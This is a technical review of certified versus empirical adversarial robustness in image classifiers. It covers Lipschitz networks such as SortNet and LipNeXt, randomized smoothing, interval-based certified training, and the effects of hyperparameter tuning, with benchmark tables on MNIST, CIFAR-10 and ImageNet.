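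1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute value of its weight on that input. Over all d comparisons, these changes add up to at most 1.
2. A neuron in the next layer combines such neurons with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its changes also total at most 1. The same holds in every later layer.
3. Each of the two class scores can therefore change by a total of 1 over d comparisons. In at least one comparison, the two scores together change by at most 2/d.
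4. The leading class must switch in that comparison, so the leads before and after add up to at most 2/d. One of them is at most 1/d, which certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, the limit is 1/1,568. A larger network or a different activation function does not raise this limit. The theorem covers every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones in its input, including AND and majority.

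The theorem limits the radius that can be certified, but the function itself can be more robust than that. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum of its inputs exactly, which solves OR with a robust radius of ½. Scaling its weights down until every layer is 1-Lipschitz leaves its predictions unchanged but shrinks the top class's lead, and therefore the certified radius.

A neuron that directly computes the maximum of the input coordinates avoids the problem. The maximum rises by 1 when any single coordinate switches on, but never changes by more than the largest change to any coordinate. If one class score is the maximum and the other is 1 minus the maximum, the lead is 1 on every input and the certified radius is ½.

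The theorem does not predict accuracy on photographs, because image classes are not OR functions of pixels, but results from GroupSort, an earlier architecture that sorts neurons in pairs, suggest that the limit matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that a GroupSort network with nine or fewer layers cannot approximate the maximum of 784 inputs with an error below ¼. Earlier researchers had used at most four layers. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, a GroupSort network kept 34% accuracy under PGD, but its certified accuracy was 2%.

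### How SortNet works

Each SortNet neuron adds its own bias to every input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. It then takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting cannot increase the largest change in the values, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞.

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be too slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, each neuron drops every value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest is the maximum only if it is kept and the largest is dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. The expected result is therefore exactly the weighted sum. At ρ = 0, the neuron uses only the maximum.

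This random dropping, called dropout, helped SortNet when Altstidl and colleagues trained it on real images alone, but not when they added generated ones. The values below the maximum may therefore help mainly by reducing overfitting, rather than by letting the network represent more functions.

### SortNet under attack

The table shows the results of Zhang and colleagues, who attacked SortNet with 100 steps of PGD. On the last two datasets, they put a small ordinary network on top of SortNet and used IBP to certify that part. The gap columns show the best adversarially trained CNN7's accuracy under attack minus the certified accuracy of SortNet, and then minus that of the interval-trained CNN7 from the earlier comparisons. Accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

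| Dataset and radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Undecided | Gap, SortNet | Gap, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01 | 98.21 | 98.14 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46 | 94.64 | 93.40 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.96 | 57.03 | 56.67 | 0.36 | 15.75 | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 | 1.11 | 2.09 | 7.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 21.57 | 18.18 | 3.39 | 14.98 | 5.43 |
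| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 14.79 | 11.93 | 9.54 | 2.39 | 15.80 | 11.22 |

For SortNet on CIFAR-10, few inputs withstand attack but lack a certificate. A stronger attack could only reduce that number, so a global Lipschitz bound is tight enough for a network trained to suit it. Nearly all of the 16-point gap at 2/255 comes from real vulnerability.

At 8/255, SortNet and the MTL-IBP network have almost the same clean accuracy, 54.8% and 54.3%, but SortNet's certified accuracy is five points higher. Both are about 24 points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained CNN7. So interval losses are not the only kind of certified training that greatly lowers clean accuracy at this radius.

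The architectures differ too much for a precise comparison. SortNet is fully connected, and its layer sizes imply about 120 million parameters, far more than CNN7 has. Its lack of convolutions may explain some of its poor results at small radii, where a network needs to recognize finer detail. Zhang and colleagues leave a convolutional SortNet to future work.

### Lipschitz networks under ℓ2

For ℓ2 certificates, designers usually make each layer's weight matrix orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The Boolean theorem does not apply to ℓ2. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is not known whether this extends to functions with several outputs.

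Lipschitz networks show that the ℓ2 gaps measured by De Bartolomeis and colleagues are partly due to the bounds used in training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 72/255, the best certified training in that study kept 37.0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training kept 61.4%. In the same setting, *LipNeXt* reports 59.2% certified accuracy for a network with 64 million parameters. The older Lipschitz designs AOL and LOT reach 56.4% and 49.5% certified accuracy, and LOT has only 18 million parameters. None of the three networks was trained on generated images.

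However, the adversarially trained baseline in that comparison is weak. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained WideResNet with about 85% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10, which was trained on generated images, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Accuracy under attack cannot rise as the radius grows, so the gap at 0.42 is at least 29 points. The LipNeXt network classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly, but the paper reports no attacks on it, so we don't know how many of the correctly classified images it fails to certify are vulnerable and how many only lack a proof.

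Programming errors can make Lipschitz certificates overstate a network's robustness. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

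### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new classifier that decides by majority vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote is then unchanged within an ℓ2 radius of

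(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

This is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier. This limits how fast the leading class's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise, so the two cannot meet at a distance smaller than the radius in the formula.

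Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by sampling and the guarantee is probabilistic. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower confidence bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% error rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. Computation may be a bigger obstacle in practice, since each prediction also needs a vote over noisy copies.

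The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the base classifier's answer on a single image. The base classifier must also classify very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, while the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify is 1.6.

Adversarial training does not prepare a network for smoothing. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) applied smoothing to a network adversarially trained under ℓ2. The smoothed network classified only 30.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 24.0%, compared with 40.4% for a network trained on Gaussian noise. The paper's own method raised the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy to 53.6%, but it chooses a noise level σ for each test image. The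 certification formula assumes the same σ for the original and the perturbed image, so it does not cover a noise level that an attacker could influence.

Hedayatnia and colleagues clean each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and distorts the image, so they trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the cleaned images hard to classify. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 from 42.8% to 46.6%.

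The table compares their results, in percent, with those of the largest LipNeXt networks. The smoothing results cover 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certificate | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 46.6 |
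| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing | 79 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing | 79 | 64 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | Smoothing | 68 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, smoothing's certified accuracy is about 22 points below the 85% attacked accuracy on RobustBench. Better proofs could not fully close that gap, because the smoothed classifier gets only 75.2% of clean images right. Even if every one of those images were certified, about ten of the 22 points would remain.

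On ImageNet at radius 0.5, smoothing's certified accuracy is only five points below its clean accuracy. Attacked accuracy must lie between the two, so the proof term is at most five points. At radius 1.0, smoothing beats LipNeXt by over 40 points, which is too large a difference to be due to chance, even with only 100 images. But smoothing also uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, so the comparison is not just between certificates.

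### Smoothing under ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ certificate, but the ℓ2 ball has to reach the corners of the ℓ∞ box. With d pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74.

Changing the type of noise doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite several theoretical papers showing that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees at radii much larger than about 1/√d.

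This conversion lets us compare all three kinds of certificate on CIFAR-10. The smoothing figure for 2/255 is Hedayatnia and colleagues' result at ℓ2 radius 0.5. The figure for 8/255 is the best result with a fixed noise level at radius 1.75 in Nandy and colleagues' comparison. Both radii are slightly larger than the conversion requires, so these figures understate what smoothing can certify. All figures are in percent.

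| Measure and method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy, adversarially trained CNN7 | 72.4 | 42.5 |
| Certified accuracy, interval training (AD-CERT) | 65.1 | 35.8 |
| Certified accuracy, SortNet | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Certified accuracy, smoothing | 62.8 | 25.2 |

Smoothing comes close to interval training at 2/255 but falls far behind at 8/255. None of the methods reaches CNN7's accuracy under attack at either radius, and the best adversarially trained networks are much further ahead.

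### Costs that do not come from relaxations

Every kind of certificate can greatly reduce clean accuracy, even when few robust predictions go uncertified. Smoothing is the most informative case because it does not restrict the base classifier's weights. It loses accuracy on CIFAR-10 because the base classifier has to classify very noisy images, not because of unstable neurons or a penalty on cancelling weights.

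A plausible common cause is that each certificate uses only a few facts about the network. A Lipschitz certificate uses the lead and the constant L, and smoothing uses the vote shares. The guarantee must hold for every function that fits those facts, including ones much less robust than the actual network. Training must therefore produce larger leads or more lopsided votes than robustness alone requires. For interval bounds, training must similarly keep the intervals narrow.

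Other parts of the gap depend on interval and convex bounds. The penalty on cancellation also affects ordinary ℓ∞ Lipschitz layers, but ℓ2 certificates built from orthogonal layers avoid it. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, interval-trained networks leave about 3.3% of images undecided, compared with 0.4% for SortNet.

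## Is the gap closing?

The gap has narrowed at small perturbation radii but has barely changed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 since 2021. The best interval-based training trailed an adversarially trained CNN7 by 18 points at 2/255 in 2020 and trails it by 7 now. At 8/255, the difference has only fallen from 9 points to almost 7. Adversarial training has also improved, so the gap between the best published results at 8/255 is about as wide as in 2020.

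### Certified accuracy since 2018

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP training to certify about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and 32% at 8/255. The table shows the highest certified accuracy, in percent, that interval-based training had reached by each later year. For every year, the gap is the difference in percentage points between that accuracy and the accuracy under attack of the best adversarially trained CNN7 networks in CTBENCH, which is 72.42% at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255.

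| Year | Latest advance | Certified, 2/255 | Gap | Certified, 8/255 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | about 50 | 22 | 32.0 | 10.4 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 18.5 | 33.38 | 9.1 |
| 2021 | IBP with better initialization | 53.97 | 18.5 | 34.97 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | SABR | 62.84 | 9.6 | 35.13 | 7.4 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 9.2 | 35.44 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned in CTBENCH | 64.41 | 8.0 | 35.44 | 7.0 |
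| 2026 | AD-CERT | 65.08 | 7.3 | 35.84 | 6.6 |

At 2/255, most of the progress came in 2022, when SABR combined attacks with interval bounds. The jump looks smaller if we include other kinds of bounds. COLT, which used bounds tighter than intervals, had already certified just over 60% of images by 2020, so the best result at this radius has risen by less than five points in six years. The empirical accuracy used for comparison has also changed. In 2024, De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained a CNN7 with a single-step attack and measured 74.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would make the current gap 9.4 points.

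At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than four points in eight years, and about three of those points came by 2021. The gains since then are about as large as the variation between training runs. De Palma trained his distillation method, CC-Dist, six times and compared it with CC-IBP, the method it builds on. At 2/255, CC-Dist raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.25 points. At 8/255, the average went from 34.89% to 35.05%, with intervals of ±0.39 and ±0.50, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

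Lipschitz networks do better than ReLU networks at 8/255, which leads De Palma to suspect that ReLU networks have fundamental limits there. But ReLU networks can clearly be more robust under attack than has been certified, since an adversarially trained CNN7 keeps about 42% accuracy. If there is a limit, it is on how much of that robustness current methods can make provable.

### The gap between the best results

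SortNet, a Lipschitz network, raised certified accuracy at 8/255 to 40.39% in 2022, about five points above the best interval-based result, and training on generated images raised it to 41.78% in 2024. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues still list SortNet at 56.94%, eight points below their own method. The next table compares both kinds of certified training at 8/255 with a leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench from each period. All figures are in percent.

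| Year | Attacked accuracy, leading network | Certified, interval-based | Certified, SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65.87 | 33.38 | – |
| 2022 | 66.10 | 35.13 | 40.39 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 35.44 | 41.78 |
| 2026 | 73.71 | 35.84 | 41.78 |

The gap between empirical robustness and the best certified result fell from 32 points in 2020 to 26 in 2022, then returned to 32 as adversarial training improved. For interval-based training alone, the gap grew from 32 points to 38.

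We can only estimate a range for the gap between empirical and certified accuracy at 2/255, because RobustBench ranks networks at 8/255. The leading network is 73.71% accurate under attack at 8/255, so it must be at least that accurate at 2/255, and it cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 93.68%. It therefore leads the best certified network by between 9 and 29 points.

### What better tuning reveals

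Some of the apparent progress in certified training came from tuning newer methods more carefully than older ones. Kaulen and colleagues tested this by giving IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same tuning budget on CNN7. They point out that each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report a single setting. A method can therefore look better than another just because its paper reports a different trade-off.

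Kaulen and colleagues searched for the full range of good trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks in three searches of 100. They used a statistical model to predict both accuracies from the training settings and to choose which settings to try next. The settings included the learning rate, the optimizer, the attack strength, the training radius and the weight on the interval loss. To save time, they estimated certified accuracy during the search with fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran a complete verifier on a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

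The older methods improved a great deal. At 2/255, CTBENCH had reported 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, and the new search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%. That certified accuracy is seven points above the 53.97% published in 2020, or nearly two thirds of the rise in the first table between 2020 and 2026. The 2020 result came from a different architecture and lacked later improvements to initialization, so tuning was not the only change. Still, much of the gain that seemed to come from newer training losses can be achieved with a loss from 2020.

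At 8/255, plain IBP nearly matched MTL-IBP after tuning, with 35.35% certified accuracy against 35.74%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences this small, up to half a percentage point, as insignificant because training the same settings with different random seeds produced standard deviations that large. All four methods contributed networks to the combined Pareto front, and those at the end with high clean accuracy came from IBP and CROWN-IBP. One IBP network had 62.20% clean accuracy and 28.33% certified accuracy.

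These older methods did well partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored the clean loss, which recent comparisons had left out by setting its weight to zero throughout training. The original IBP loss was a weighted sum of the clean loss and the interval loss, with the weight on the clean loss falling during training. The search selected settings that kept a large weight on the clean loss.

Results on MNIST at radius 0.3 have converged in the same way. Tuned IBP certified 94.00% of images, slightly more than any newer method in CTBENCH. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has probably reached a barrier on this task, and they advise caution about small reported gains.

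The newer losses do help at small radii. At 2/255, the best SABR and MTL-IBP networks reached about 64.5% certified accuracy, compared with 60.9% for CROWN-IBP and 56.0% for IBP after the same tuning. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier work as about 2%, but their table shows gains over CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network of 3.8 points in clean accuracy and 2.9 in certified accuracy. The new certified accuracy is also 2.5 points above AD-CERT's, which halves the gap to the 33.16% that CTBENCH's adversarially trained network achieves under attack, from about 5 points to 2.5.

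There may be more to gain on TinyImageNet. The best MTL-IBP networks had an IBP weight of about 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, so a smaller weight might work better. The search may also have missed good networks at 2/255, where the fast verifiers ranked MTL-IBP networks poorly. Among the networks that received complete verification, the rank correlation between the fast estimates and the final certified accuracies was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255.

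### Tuning on the test set

All the results above are flawed because researchers tuned the training settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the Pareto fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks do on new images. But if the networks trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, having less training data could also explain part of the decline.

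The inflation matters most where reported gains are small. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 35%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Different networks share much of that error because they are tested on the same images, but picking the best of 300 still favours networks that happen to do well on those images. At 8/255, this effect could account for the entire improvement since 2021.

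Tuning on the test images can also inflate the results of adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on held-out images instead, they lost almost no accuracy under attack. But nobody has tested the other settings this way, so we don't know how much tuning them on held-out images would change the gap.

### Scale on each side

Record accuracy under attack rose mainly through larger networks, generated images and more computation. Training the current leader took over 10^21 arithmetic operations, according to Brau and colleagues. Certified training under pixel limits has never used resources on that scale.

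In the tuning study, the search for MTL-IBP at 8/255 took 340 hours on one H100, a GPU for large-scale machine learning. Even if those hours covered only one of the three searches, each network took less than four hours. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so one network used no more than about 10^19 operations. The record holder used at least 80 times as many.

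The computation needed for verification discourages larger experiments. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent about 880 hours on the searches for all four methods and 3,900 hours verifying the selected networks. Verification and interval training also get harder as networks grow.

Modestly larger networks have not clearly helped either. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at 2/255 with shallower, deeper, narrower and wider versions of CNN7. The wide version did very well, but more than half of the networks on SABR's combined front had the standard width. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image in this test, which may have favoured smaller networks. Generated data has hardly been tested with interval losses, because Altstidl and colleagues, who ran the one large experiment, probably never trained at the full radius.

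Lipschitz networks are easier to scale because certifying an image takes a single run of the network. *LipNeXt* reached a billion parameters, but its certificates are for ℓ2-bounded perturbations. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by changing how the optimizer updates them, whereas most earlier designs recompute an orthogonal matrix inside each layer during training. It also uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation. Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on rounding errors throughout training and in the final certificate.

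Researchers have also been unable to adopt the transformer, the architecture behind most of the largest AI models, for certified training. Its attention layers multiply together quantities that depend on the input, so their output can change arbitrarily fast as the input grows, and no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

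We therefore cannot tell how much of the 32-point gap between records would remain if both sides had equal resources. Existing evidence suggests that certified training would gain less from extra resources. SortNet stopped improving after about a million generated images, and doubling the width of CNN7 added at most about a point of certified accuracy.

### What closing the gap would be worth

Some researchers doubt that higher certified accuracy would make deployed systems much safer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their main objection is that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. For example, a useless classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75 would receive a certificate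 for every prediction.

Certified accuracy avoids this objection because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly. The constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes. But computing certified accuracy requires labels, which a deployed system does not have for new inputs, so its operator sees only a prediction and a radius.

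Even without labels, the radius is more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest. Suppose a system certifies an incoming image at radius ε, and an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε. The original image then lies inside the certified box, so the attack did not change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. An altered image that does change the prediction can still have a certificate, but only for a radius smaller than the attacker's change.

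Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but their other objections concern attackers who do not. A certificate for small pixel changes usually gives no guarantee for a rotated or shifted image, and it does not cover attacks that plant a hidden weakness during training or steal the model. An operator who hears that a model is "certified" may leave out other protections. Attackers who can see certificates can also use them to narrow their search, because certificates show where no perturbation can succeed. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

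Most of these objections apply equally to accuracy under attack, since AutoAttack at 8/255 doesn't test rotations or training-time tampering either. The risk of helping an attacker is specific to certificates, and operators can reduce it by keeping them private.

The case for certificates is that accuracy under attack guarantees nothing, even against small pixel changes. Cullen and colleagues describe ordinary defences as responses to particular attacks. Adversarial training countered single-step attacks, but multi-step attacks followed, and researchers then broke a defence meant to stop those. Brau and colleagues point out that testing in general cannot rule out perturbations nobody has tried. A certificate also holds against future attacks, as long as they stay within the certified radius and the verification software is correct.

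The value of closing the gap also depends on how it closes. A better verifier for adversarially trained networks would help us judge how far to trust them without changing their behaviour. Better certified training would produce networks that make fewer mistakes on clean images and under attack. Someone who needs robustness at 8/255 can choose a network that classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under the strongest known attacks, or one that classifies only about 55% of clean images correctly but guarantees correct classification of 41.78% under any attack of that size. The guarantee is worth the lower accuracy only if an undiscovered attack would do serious harm and attackers are limited to small pixel changes.
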